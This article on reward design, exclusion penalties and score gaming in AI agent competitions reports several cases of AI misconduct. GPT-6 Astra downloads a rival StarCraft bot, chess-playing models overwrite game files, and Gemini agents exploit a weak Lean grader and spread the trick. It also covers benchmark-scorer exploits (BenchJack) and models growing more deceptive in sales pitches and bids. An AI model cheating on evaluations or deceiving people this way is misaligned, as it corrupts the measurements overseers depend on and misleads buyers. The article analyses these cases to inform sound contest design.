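# Reward Design and Exclusion Penalties in Competitions Between AI Agents

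## How competitions between AI agents work

The entrants in a competition between AI agents may be hand-written programs, policies (rules for choosing actions) produced by training, or language models that act through tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Researchers run these competitions to compare systems, and developers run them to train systems against one another. Organizers must decide what to score, how to reward good scores, and what happens to an agent that breaks the rules or falls too far behind.

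### The StarSkirmish case

A small incident from October 2026 illustrates most parts of how these competitions work. It happened in StarSkirmish, an independent contest built by Kai McPheeters, in which language models write C++ programs ("bots") that play *StarCraft: Brood War*, a strategy game from 1998. Each model's bot plays Protoss, one of the game's three factions, against the other models' bots and bots written by human programmers. Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft* distinguishes two versions of the contest. In the original, a model has one hour, during which it can compile code, play practice matches and study the records. It is scored on a scale where Stardust, the strongest human-written opponent, has 100 points. The longer version, Hillclimb, has no one-hour limit, and the models work their way up through five tiers of opponents. The incident happened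 in Hillclimb, though several news reports say the one-hour limit applied.

On 2 October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was competing against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot, when Astra downloaded Stardust and tried to use it in place of its own StarCraft bot. La Nación's *Pusieron a un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft* (2026) reproduces a post in which McPheeters wrote that Astra "just cheated by downloading a copy of Stardust". *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) quotes a second post, in which he said he was rolling back Astra's code so that it was "not contaminated" and letting the model continue.

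Reports differ on which rule Astra broke. According to Kicevski, the task was to build a bot, not to import a finished one. Bauer, in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*, describes a stricter rule, under which the models could train against established bots but could not read their source code. An organiser can check for a breach of Kicevski's rule, the use of Stardust, by comparing the entry with known bots. Under Bauer's rule, opening the code is a breach even if none of it ends up in the entry, so detecting one requires a log of what the agent opened. McPheeters's two posts cite no rule and are consistent with either version.

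Reports also differ on the aftermath. Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra, de OpenAI, no pudo vencer a un bot humano* (2026) says that McPheeters announced some hours later that Astra had beaten higher-level bots with its own code restored. La Nación agrees and adds that only Pluto remained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) reports that on 4 October McPheeters asked in public whether Astra could avoid going "0 — 1000", and answered two hours later that it could not. The accounts are consistent if those losses were all to Pluto. That seems likely because McPheeters had announced a live match between Astra and Pluto the same day, but Slashdot doesn't name the opponent.

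McPheeters also wrote that Astra "got frustrated" against strong opponents. Infobae reports that he declined to say whether the model was frustrated in any human sense, which is somewhat at odds with his post. Playtech's statement that there is no evidence of anger is better supported. The accounts do establish that Astra was struggling, that it had the tools to fetch code, and that a stronger bot was available to download.

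The case illustrates the basic terms. The score is the number a competition computes from what an agent did, here points or wins. The reward is what the agent is trained or told to maximise, which for Astra was presumably progress up the tiers, since that was its task. A prize rule turns scores into rewards, and changing it can change a contest even if the scores stay the same. If two agents score 60 and 40 and share a purse of 100, payment by score gives them 60 and 40, while paying only the winner gives them 100 and 0. A breach is a violation of a rule, and a sanction is the organiser's response, here the rollback. Gaming means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Wins by Stardust under Astra's name would have been gaming whatever the rules said, because they would have measured Stardust's author, Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen, rather than Astra.

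### Games, equilibria and honest bids

Game theory lets a designer work out what a set of rules encourages before any agent has played. A multi-agent game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for moving between states, and one reward function per agent. At each step every agent picks an action. The game then passes from state *s* to state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, a₁, …, aₙ), and agent *i* receives the reward rᵢ(*s*, a₁, …, aₙ). Each agent tries to make the expected total of its own rewards as large as possible, and that total depends on what everyone else does. In a match between two StarCraft bots, the state is the map with all its units and resources, the actions are orders to units, and the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every step before the end. (Neither bot sees the whole map, so a fuller definition also gives each agent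 its own observations.)

In StarSkirmish, StarCraft is part of a larger game. Language models play the larger game by writing, testing and fetching code, and a StarCraft match is used only to compute the score. Downloading Stardust isn't a move in StarCraft, so a designer who specified only the StarCraft game would have missed it. Agents with tools can take any action the tools permit, whether or not the rules mention it. Older contests for hand-written bots had a milder form of this problem. For example, the StarCraft contest rules hosted by Memorial University forbid bots to read or write outside the directories provided.

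Now suppose two agents compete for a prize of 100 that goes to the winner, and each can either build its own bot or copy a strong one. Two bots of the same kind each win half the time, and a copied bot beats a home-made one nine times in ten. (The numbers are invented.) The expected rewards, first agent's first, are:

| | Second agent builds | Second agent copies |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent builds** | 50, 50 | 10, 90 |
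| **First agent copies** | 90, 10 | 50, 50 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. If both agents build, either could go from 50 to 90 by copying instead, so this is not an equilibrium. If both copy, an agent that switched back to building would drop from 50 to 10, so this is an equilibrium. Each agent gets the same 50 as if both had built, but the contest no longer measures bot-building.

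If the organiser catches every copy and awards the whole prize to the other agent (or to nobody, when both copy), copying earns 0 and building earns at least 50. The only equilibrium is then for both agents to build. A rollback like the one in StarSkirmish changes the game much less. Against an opponent that builds, an agent that copies gets 90 if the copy goes undetected. If the organiser spots the copy, the agent goes back to its own code and still gets 50, so it loses only time by trying. This is a weak sanction, but restoring the old code kept the measurement usable. McPheeters was comparing two models, and removing one would have ended the comparison.

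A competition is incentive compatible if each agent does best for itself by behaving as the designer wants, for example by reporting honestly. Suppose two agents bid for an hour on a shared computer, which is worth 10 to the first and 6 to the second. If the winner pays its own bid, the first agent gains nothing by bidding an honest 10, but gains 3 by bidding 7, which still wins. If the winner pays the loser's bid, an honest 10 wins the hour for 6, a gain of 4. No other bid does better, because any bid above 6 wins at the same price and any bid below 6 loses the hour. The second agent can't improve on honesty either, since outbidding the first would mean paying 10 for something worth 6.

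The second auction is incentive compatible in a strong sense, because honesty is best whatever the other agent bids. A weaker version requires only that honesty be best when the others are honest too. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, but there may be others. The same distinction applies when organisers ask agents to report one another's breaches.

### Three routes from a rule to behaviour

An entry in a reward table can change what a piece of software does in three ways. The table doesn't explain them, and a designer needs to know which are available.

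Training changes the agent's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. After each game the training algorithm makes actions that preceded a better-than-usual reward more probable, and actions that preceded a worse one less probable. In the simplest version the change in the parameters θ is

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the agent gives to action *a* in state *s*, the gradient ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises log π fastest, R is the reward that followed, b is a typical reward, and α sets the step size. If b is 50 and a copying agent forfeits everything, R − b is −50 and the update pushes the probability of copying down. The agent never needs a statement of the rule. It does have to copy at least once during training, and the organiser has to catch it, because a penalty that never falls in training leaves no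 trace in the parameters.

A prompt, by contrast, adds the rule as text in the model's input and leaves the parameters unchanged. Its effect depends on how earlier training shaped the model's response to such text. Fortune (2025) describes a chess test in which Palisade Research told several models to try to win against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and gave them a command line for entering moves. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 were quick to cheat. The methods researchers saw included overwriting the game's files and using Stockfish to pick moves. Other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cheated when prompted. These models are now old, and although the test shows that a prompt can lead to cheating, it doesn't prove that a prohibition prevents it. The test does suggest that the same prompt can affect different models quite differently.

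Bauer says that the ban on reading source code was explicit, but does not say whether it was in Astra's prompt. If it was, telling the model about the ban was not enough to make it comply. If the ban appeared only in a public description of the contest, Astra may never have received it.

The third route is through developers, who keep, copy and re-enter some agents and drop others according to results. This changes the mix of agents without changing any single agent. Stardust's licence was written in response to such copying. According to Bauer, it forbids anyone to enter a modified copy in a StarCraft AI competition without Nielsen's written consent, because in 2018 people had flooded tournaments with barely altered copies of Nielsen's previous bot, Locutus. What spreads this way depends on what developers look at. LLM Skirmish, another contest in which language models write game-playing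 code, publishes wins, losses and an Elo rating (a measure of strength computed from match results), with Claude Opus 4.5 in first place on 85 wins and 15 losses. A developer who chose agents using only a table like this would keep a successful cheat along with the honest winners.

### Kinds of exclusion

The rollback left Astra in the contest. An exclusion penalty instead removes the agent for one round, for a period or permanently, and the agent loses the rewards it would have earned while excluded. Disqualification is exclusion of any length for breaking a rule.

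The mildest penalty is a forfeit, the loss of a single game or round. Memorial University's rules count a time-out as a loss, and the *General Rules* of the competition for microRTS, a small strategy game, count a crash as one. Neither fault is cheating, and the cause is often just unreliable code.

Elimination excludes an agent for scoring too low. In the MicroRTS LLM Competition of 2026, each model plays a single-elimination series against six reference programs. This format requires fewer games, but if a model loses to an early opponent, there is no evidence of how it would have done against the later ones. The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition of 2015 instead used a round robin, in which every bot played every other bot on each of ten maps, so weak bots played to the end.

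A suspension removes an agent for a fixed period and a permanent ban removes it for good. How much either costs depends on the continuation value, the total future reward an agent can expect if it stays. An agent with ten rounds ahead of it and an expected reward of 5 in each has a continuation value of 50. Forfeiting one round costs it 5, a three-round suspension costs 15, and a ban costs the full 50. With one round left, all three cost 5. (Whether such a loss outweighs the gain from cheating is a separate calculation, which also involves the odds of detection.)

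### How exclusion works, and when a threat can't

Exclusion can reduce breaches by deterrence, incapacitation or selection. Deterrence means that agents avoid the breach because of the consequences. Incapacitation means that a removed agent can no longer commit the breach, and this works even on an agent that has no information about the rule. The weakness of incapacitation is that software is easy to copy, so banning one entry achieves little if the developer can enter the same model under another name.

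Selection can reduce cheating by removing agents that break the rules and copying those that remain. Imagine a league of 100 agents, 20 of which cheat. Each season the organiser removes half the cheats, and developers fill the empty places with copies of the remaining agents, in proportion to their numbers. The cheats' share falls from 20% to about 11%, then 6%, then 3%, although no agent has changed its behaviour. If developers instead copy only the top scorers, and those are the cheats that escaped, ten new cheats replace the ten removed and the share stays at 20%.

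Of the three, only deterrence depends on the threat reaching the agent. The probability that a language model copies a rival's code depends on its parameters and its input. If no training run has ever applied the penalty and no text in the input mentions it, both are the same whether the penalty is a forfeit or a lifetime ban, so a harsher penalty doesn't change the probability of copying. If McPheeters had banned Astra on the spot under an unannounced rule, the ban would have stopped further breaches in that run but could not have deterred the one that had already happened.

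A model may learn about penalties in ways the organiser didn't plan. It may read the contest's website if it has a browser, and its training text will have included plenty about disqualified athletes and expelled students, so it may avoid copying even if nobody has warned it. But this deterrence comes from a general expectation of punishment, so an organiser who doubles the penalty without announcing it doesn't deter the model any further. Announcing the penalty isn't sufficient either. If a model's task ends with the current session, future rounds may not count towards anything it was trained or told to maximise. The threat of exclusion then works only to the extent that training has made the model respond to warnings.

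Exclusion penalties may influence developers more easily than the agents themselves. A company or hobbyist who could lose a place in next year's contest has a continuation value in the ordinary sense, and can retrain the agent, rewrite its prompt or remove its browser access.

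## Choosing a score that is hard to game

Developers respond to scores as well as to the threat of exclusion, and many scores work well enough until agents compete on them. Suppose 100 agents take a programming test. Ninety-five do the work and score between 0 and 90, in line with their ability, while five fool the checker and score 100. An organiser who inspected a random handful of entries would probably find nothing wrong, because 95% of the scores are accurate. But the top five scores are all wrong, and those are the agents that win prizes and that developers copy. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

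Scoring errors have three main causes. The checker may accept wrong work, the score may leave out harm to others, or entrants may choose which of their results to show. Knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy. For example, a better checker won't stop an agent from making real sales by lying, nor will an honesty rule keep a developer from entering 27 times and publishing the best result.

### When the checker accepts wrong work

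In 2026, Google DeepMind ran into a faulty checker in an experiment meant to show how agents collaborate. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that a hundred agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library, to which the platform added every proof that passed the grader. Each problem went permanently to the first agent with an accepted proof.

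*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that the problems ranged from simple exercises to open conjectures. It also quotes the agents' instructions, which said that proofs had to be "mathematically genuine" and that any attempt to get round the checks would be detected and earn "zero credit". Only a weak grader enforced these rules. It filtered keywords, compared text and ran Lean, but *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) explains that it did not fully check that a submission proved the intended statement.

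After 57 minutes the group had valid proofs for 37 problems. Then one agent found that it could prove something trivial and have the grader accept it as a proof of the real problem. The platform filed the fake proofs in the library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. Some passed it on in private messages. Within 27 minutes the group had fake proofs accepted for the remaining 34 problems. This was about twice its earlier rate, even though no agent had managed to solve these problems before. An organiser watching the rate of solutions would have had good reason to stop the run.

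Nine of the agents used the exploit without hesitation, and five more refused at first but used it later. Another 24 objected, and 62 never noticed it. Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 24 declined to use it, and the instruction not to cheat may be part of the reason, though only a run without the instruction could show how much it mattered. The Next Web therefore goes too far in concluding that the instruction failed entirely. The instruction did fail to protect the score, because one accepted proof closed a problem to every agent, and 14 cheating agents were enough to use up all the problems.

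The five agents that changed their minds partly explained why in writing. One had seen fake proofs pass and wrote that the threat in its prompt "now appears to be a bluff". Clark reports that others had lost problem after problem to cheats while working on genuine proofs. A model's stated reasons may not be the causes of its behaviour, but these fit the incentives, since the organisers had announced a penalty and the agents could see from the library that nobody was applying it.

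The two dozen objectors did more than abstain. One messaged other agents, filed bug reports and stopped work until the organisers restored the contest's integrity. Another confirmed the flaw, posted a public warning and left. Others asked the organisers to strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. Several proposed repairs, which Kumari notes went beyond adding keywords to the filter. They suggested checking, in an isolated environment, that the theorem proved was the one originally set. None of this changed the outcome, because the agents could not remove a proof or penalise anyone, and no one read the channel they complained in until afterwards.

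All 100 agents ran the same model, so the split between cheats and objectors must have come from chance and from differences in their inputs: the persona each was assigned, the messages it received and the problems it had lost. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But the exact shares come from one run of one model, and could easily change with a different model or a slower exploit.

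Weak checkers appear to be common. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports a University of California, Berkeley, audit of eight standard tests for AI agents. An agent built to attack the scoring solved none of the tasks but got 100%, or very nearly, on six of the tests, about 98% on GAIA (general assistance), and 73% on OSWorld (operating a desktop computer).

The Berkeley researchers soon extended the audit to ten benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark computes its scores, list the flaws, and build a working exploit. To keep the test fair, the exploit had to start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model under test. BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on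 nine of the ten benchmarks. In some, the agent and the scoring program shared a computer, so the agent could alter what the scorer read. In others, the agent could access the correct answers, or text in a submission could sway the language model that graded it.

These figures measure the scores an attacker could get, and most scores on the leaderboards may be legitimate. But Wang and colleagues cite an exception, IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. The model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from known fixes in the projects' histories. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%.

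The team also used BenchJack to repair four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, alternating attacks and patches. The share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two benchmarks, OSWorld and the web-browsing test WebArena, it reached zero within three rounds. BenchJack could no longer find an exploit in those two, but a stronger attacker might.

### When the score omits a cost to others

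A sales agent that lies about a product can still make a real sale. The sales count is then correct, but it leaves out the harm to the buyer.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training on such a score makes models more deceptive. The study trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on both and chose one. Training then made the model more likely to produce the message that the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged misrepresentation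 or disinformation.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is against the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages flagged as deceptive, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
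| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, neither the product description nor the untrained model's pitch mentioned what a watch case was made of. After training with text feedback, the model praised the case's soft silicone. In another, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post.

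The paper's summary pairs figures from different training methods or models, which makes the trade-off between performance and deception look neater than it was. For sales, it sets a 6.3% gain against a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Within the same training method, Llama's 6.3-point gain came with a 5.7% rise, and its 5.9-point gain came with the 14.0% rise. For elections, the summary combines Llama's 4.9-point gain with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation, although Llama's own rise was 26.2%. The most striking pair, a 7.5-point gain in engagement and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, does come from a single model and method. However, that row of the results table shows the largest rise in deception, and the row below it shows a fall.

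It is less clear that the deception caused the extra sales. When Qwen learned only from the readers' choices, its misrepresentation rose by 57%, but its win rate barely changed, reaching 50.1%. With the same training, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 6%, and its win rate reached 56.3%. If deception were driving sales, one would expect Qwen to have gained more than Llama. A designer should still worry about the rise in deception, even if it was only a by-product, because the score did not penalize it.

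A simulated audience may not behave like a real one. El and Zou checked this for sales by showing people pairs of pitches. The trained Llama's pitch won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated figure. This is decent support for one model's sales gains, but the participants saw only descriptions, while a real customer can look up the product or return it. The deception results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the simulated audience's biographies with demographic profiles, win rates still rose and misrepresentation in sales rose 18% on average, but disinformation in elections did not change on average.

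The judge is another source of uncertainty. People checked 20 messages for each kind of harm and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but 20 messages are too few to measure its error rate when deception is this rare. If 1 message in 100 is deceptive and the judge also wrongly flags 1 honest message in 100, about half of its flags are false. A change in style, such as more confident adjectives, could then look like a rise in dishonesty.

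Agents can also become more deceptive without any change to their parameters. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a bidding arena with 50 scenarios. In each scenario, two agents compete for a client's contract, and each has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders claim. An auditor, also GPT-4o, checks the claims against the profiles and marks the false ones. After a session, the agent reads the transcript, draws a lesson from it and rewrites its own instructions. The figures below compare agents with no explicit permission to deceive before and after one such revision.

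| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with at least one falsehood | Turns with deceptive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |

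After learning from the transcripts, every model won more and deceived more. But all of them had already been deceiving in at least 84% of sessions when they won almost nothing, so deception alone was not enough to win. Explicit permission to deceive raised GPT-5's deceptive turns to 78% but its win rate only to 8%. The agents must have learned something else from the transcripts, perhaps how to lie more convincingly or what kind of pitch GPT-4o likes.

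Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rivals cannot displace once it is common, but one revision per agent is not enough to establish that. They also argue that deceptive strategies transfer better than honest ones, though the difference was only three scenarios. Qwen won in all nine new scenarios with instructions it had written while aiming to deceive, and in six with instructions it had written while aiming to be honest.

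It is also unclear how honest the agents with an honesty goal were. Gemini won every contract after revising its instructions with honesty as the goal, but the auditor counted more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without that goal. The paper interprets this as more forceful rhetoric, although it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The results therefore don't show whether an honest bidder could have won.

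Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the arena also leaves out reputation. A client who discovers a lie can take the next contract elsewhere, and the liar then bears some of the cost that the arena omits. This never happens in a one-off sale to a stranger, so the arena is probably a better guide to that kind of market.

### When entrants choose which results to show

A fair task with a reliable checker can still produce a misleading ranking. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model estimates each entrant's strength from these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many variants of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4,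 and Google tested ten between January and March. The researchers found no private entries from academic labs.

To see what this is worth, suppose that every variant has the same true score of 1200, and that luck with the voters adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single entry has a 16% chance of scoring above 1210. With ten entries, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or 82%. The expected value of the best score rises like this:

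| Number of equally good entries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 1200 | 1206 | 1208 | 1215 | 1220 |

The variants are all equally good, but the developer has still gained 20 points. A rival whose single entry has a true score of 1210 would usually rank below that developer. The first few extra entries bring most of the gain, so a developer doesn't need Meta's resources to benefit.

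Noise of this size is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation is 10 or 11.

They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. Part of that gap may be a real difference in quality, and there is nothing wrong with a developer releasing the better of two versions, but the published score also includes luck. A second round of votes on the chosen version would separate quality from luck, because only quality carries over. In the example above, the winner with 1220 would score 1200 on average the second time.

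It is hard to say how much private testing inflated the actual rankings. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differ in quality, but they describe the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

Private variants give a developer more data as well as more chances at a lucky score, because each variant collects visitors' prompts. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. A developer with many private variants can therefore prepare for this leaderboard more thoroughly than its rivals.

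Many of the researchers behind the paper work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. The paper acknowledges this, and also grants that developers have a legitimate need to test unfinished models without revealing whose they are. LMArena published a policy in December 2024 promising to show models to voters at consistent rates, but the researchers found large differences in those rates between developers in the following months.

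### What the remedies cost

Stronger checks can catch wrong work that would otherwise pass, but they take engineering time and computing power, and a strict checker may reject honest work that it doesn't recognise. Good checks are also hard to write. Buntz reports that OpenAI retired a widely used version of SWE-bench after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. According to The Next Web, the DeepMind researchers think exploiters move faster than patches, and would rather see shared rules with graduated sanctions. The BenchJack repairs suggest that patching can be quite effective if the underlying design is sound and the attacks come before the contest opens. Someone should also read the agents' complaints during the contest, which takes staff time and requires a way to handle false reports.

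Hidden tests stop agents from looking up the answers, because the organiser keeps the solutions and test cases on a machine that the agents cannot reach. This makes it harder for entrants to learn from their mistakes, and outsiders cannot verify the scoring. The organiser also has to keep writing new tests, because every score it returns reveals a little about the current ones. Hidden tests would not have helped much in the DeepMind case, where the flaw was in the grader and the agents did not need the answers.

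An organiser can deduct points for harm that the score omits. Each false claim in a sales pitch might lose an agent more points than the sale earns, with the penalty raised further to make up for claims that go unnoticed. This requires somebody who can tell which claims are false. The auditor in the bidding arena had the bidders' private profiles, but a real organiser would have to obtain such information or pay people to investigate a sample. A language model is a cheaper judge, but once its verdict counts towards the score, agents have a reason to fool it, and its false alarms take points from honest agents. El and Zou suggest using judges of this kind during training, and warn that no single one will catch every form of misconduct. It would be sensible to keep a second judge out of the score and use it only to check whether the first still works.

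To curb selective reporting, Singh and colleagues propose a public limit on the number of private variants each developer can test at once, for instance three, and permanently publishing every score. A limit of three would still leave an advantage of 8 points in the example above, compared with 20 for 27 entries. It would also deprive developers of useful feedback, and they might be able to evade it with a second account. Publishing every score exposes the selection but may discourage developers from testing risky ideas. A third option is to let developers test freely, then collect fresh votes on the version they choose and publish only that second score, whatever it is. This removes the benefit of luck but requires more votes, and it seems the best trade-off of the three. Removing the advantage in data would still require a limit on private testing or equal access to the prompts.

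## Turning scores into prizes

Even an accurate score can encourage the wrong behaviour if the organiser turns it into rewards carelessly. An organiser can pay by score, or pay by rank with a fixed prize for each place. The extreme version of paying by rank is winner-take-all, where only first place earns anything.

### Safe and risky strategies

Suppose an agent faces two rivals who always score 80 and 40, and it can play safe or gamble. The safe strategy always scores 60. The risky one scores 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 20, for an average of 36. Playing safe always brings second place, while gambling brings first place a fifth of the time and last place otherwise. The agent's expected rewards are:

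| Prize rule | Safe strategy | Risky strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by score, 1 per point | 60 | 36 |
| Payment by rank: 60, 30 and 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Payment by rank: 90, 10 and 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Winner-take-all: 100, 0 and 0 | 0 | 20 |

Payment by score favours the safe strategy, and winner-take-all favours the risky one, because second place is then worth no more than last. Payment by rank can favour either strategy. If last place earns nothing, this agent should choose the risky one whenever the second prize is less than a fifth of the first.

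The gamble is also bad for the organiser. When it succeeds, an agent that averages 36 beats one that always scores 80, and anyone who then uses the winner gets an average of 36. Playing more rounds can make this less likely. If the agent gambles separately in each of ten rounds and the organiser ranks agents by total score, it needs at least eight successes to win, and the chance of that is below 1 in 10,000. But extra rounds don't help if a single gamble decides them all, as when an agent bets that every opponent has the same weakness.

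Training under winner-take-all can teach this agent to gamble, because only the risky strategy earns it anything. Language models already differ in how much risk they take. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 won 30.8% of its games against a mix of models, while the more conservative Gemini and Qwen won 8.1% and 12.1%. Its average winning stack was 130 in those games, compared with 413 when it played only copies of itself. A contest that counts wins would therefore suit it better than one that counts the size of each win. The models presumably also differ in skill, so the figures don't show how much of the gap in win rates comes from risk-taking.

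Despite these problems, organisers have practical reasons to pay by rank. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out that one large prize attracts more attention than many small ones, and that a single payment is cheaper to administer. Their example is the $1,000,000 Netflix offered for the best algorithm for predicting film ratings. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld adds that paying by score rewards people merely for entering. An entry fee would offset this, but might bring the contest under gambling regulations.

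Some contests combine two prize rules. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a contest for humans and language models made up of three tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields. In each tournament, every strategy played every other once. The top 100 places earned prize points, with 200 for first place, and the entrant with the most prize points overall won lunch with the organisers. The points reward a respectable finish, but only the overall winner gets the lunch, so an entrant who wants it and expects to come third has a reason to choose a riskier strategy.

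### Harming rivals

Ranking also gives agents a reason to hurt one another. Suppose the two leaders of a tournament have 52 and 50 points, and the agent in second place can give up 1 point to reduce its rival's score by 5. This would waste a point if agents were paid by score, but under ranking it lets the agent win by 49 to 47.

This matters most in tournaments meant to find cooperative strategies. These tournaments often use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents both do well if they cooperate, but each can do better in any single round by betraying the other. Oesterheld imagines a version in which an agent can occasionally inflict a loss of 100 on its opponent, undetected and at no loss to itself. A ranked agent would always have a reason to do this, while an agent that cared only about its own points would have none.

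How much agents gain from such harm depends on the game and the number of entrants. With only two, a point the rival loses is worth as much as a point gained. With many, a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be an agent's main rival for first place. But if only two agents have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, their matches are again purely competitive. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where agents have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves, and larger in complex games. Agents with tools probably have even more ways to hurt rivals, such as overloading a shared server.

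His remedy is to split the entrants at random into groups A and B. Each agent in A plays every agent in B, but the organiser ranks each agent only against the others in its own group. An agent then never meets anyone it has to outrank, so it gains nothing by harming an opponent. A play-off between the two group winners would partly undo this, because an agent could benefit from weakening a strong opponent it might meet again. The organiser therefore has to accept two winners.

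The split also gives less information about each agent. With 40 entrants, each agent faces 39 opponents in a full round robin but only 20 when the field is split into two groups of 20. (Oesterheld gives 19, which seems to be a slip.) If an agent's results vary from opponent to opponent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of its average rises from 1.6 to 2.2. More matches against the same 20 opponents would not remove this error, because those opponents may suit one agent's style.

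Outsiders can also undermine the remedy by ranking the two groups together. If the organiser publishes the agents, anyone can run the full round robin and announce a single ranking. If the organiser publishes only scores, a journalist can call the highest scorer across both groups the real winner. Agents whose developers care about that unofficial title then have a reason to be spiteful again. The organiser could publish only each score's distance from the top of its group, but if an agent in one group is nearly identical to an agent in the other, outsiders can use the pair to align the two scales. Publishing only ranks prevents this, but it hides how close the contest was and makes gambling more attractive, because a close second place looks no better than a distant one.

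The same principle applies when agents judge one another's work. An organiser shouldn't ask an agent to mark an entry it is competing against. Oesterheld notes that researchers have proposed the same separation for academic peer review.

### Why the top score breaks honesty

Forecasting competitions are the case where researchers have worked out incentive compatibility exactly. Entrants report probabilities for future events, or for the labels of test items in a machine-learning contest, and the organiser wants them to report what they believe.

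A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its highest expected score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The usual example is the quadratic rule,

S(y, x) = 1 − (y − x)²,

where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecaster that believes the probability is p, the expected score works out to

1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)².

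Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when y = p. A forecaster that believes the chance is 80% therefore expects a score of 0.84 if it reports honestly and 0.8175 if it reports 95%. If the organiser pays by score, the forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting honestly.

Now suppose that only the top score wins a prize, and a rival reports 90%. An honest report of 80% beats the rival only if the event doesn't happen, which the forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. A report of 95% beats the rival if the event does happen. Exaggerating therefore lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.0225 but raises its chance of winning from 20% to 80%. Witkowski and colleagues use this example to show why a proper scoring rule isn't enough to encourage honest reports in such a contest.

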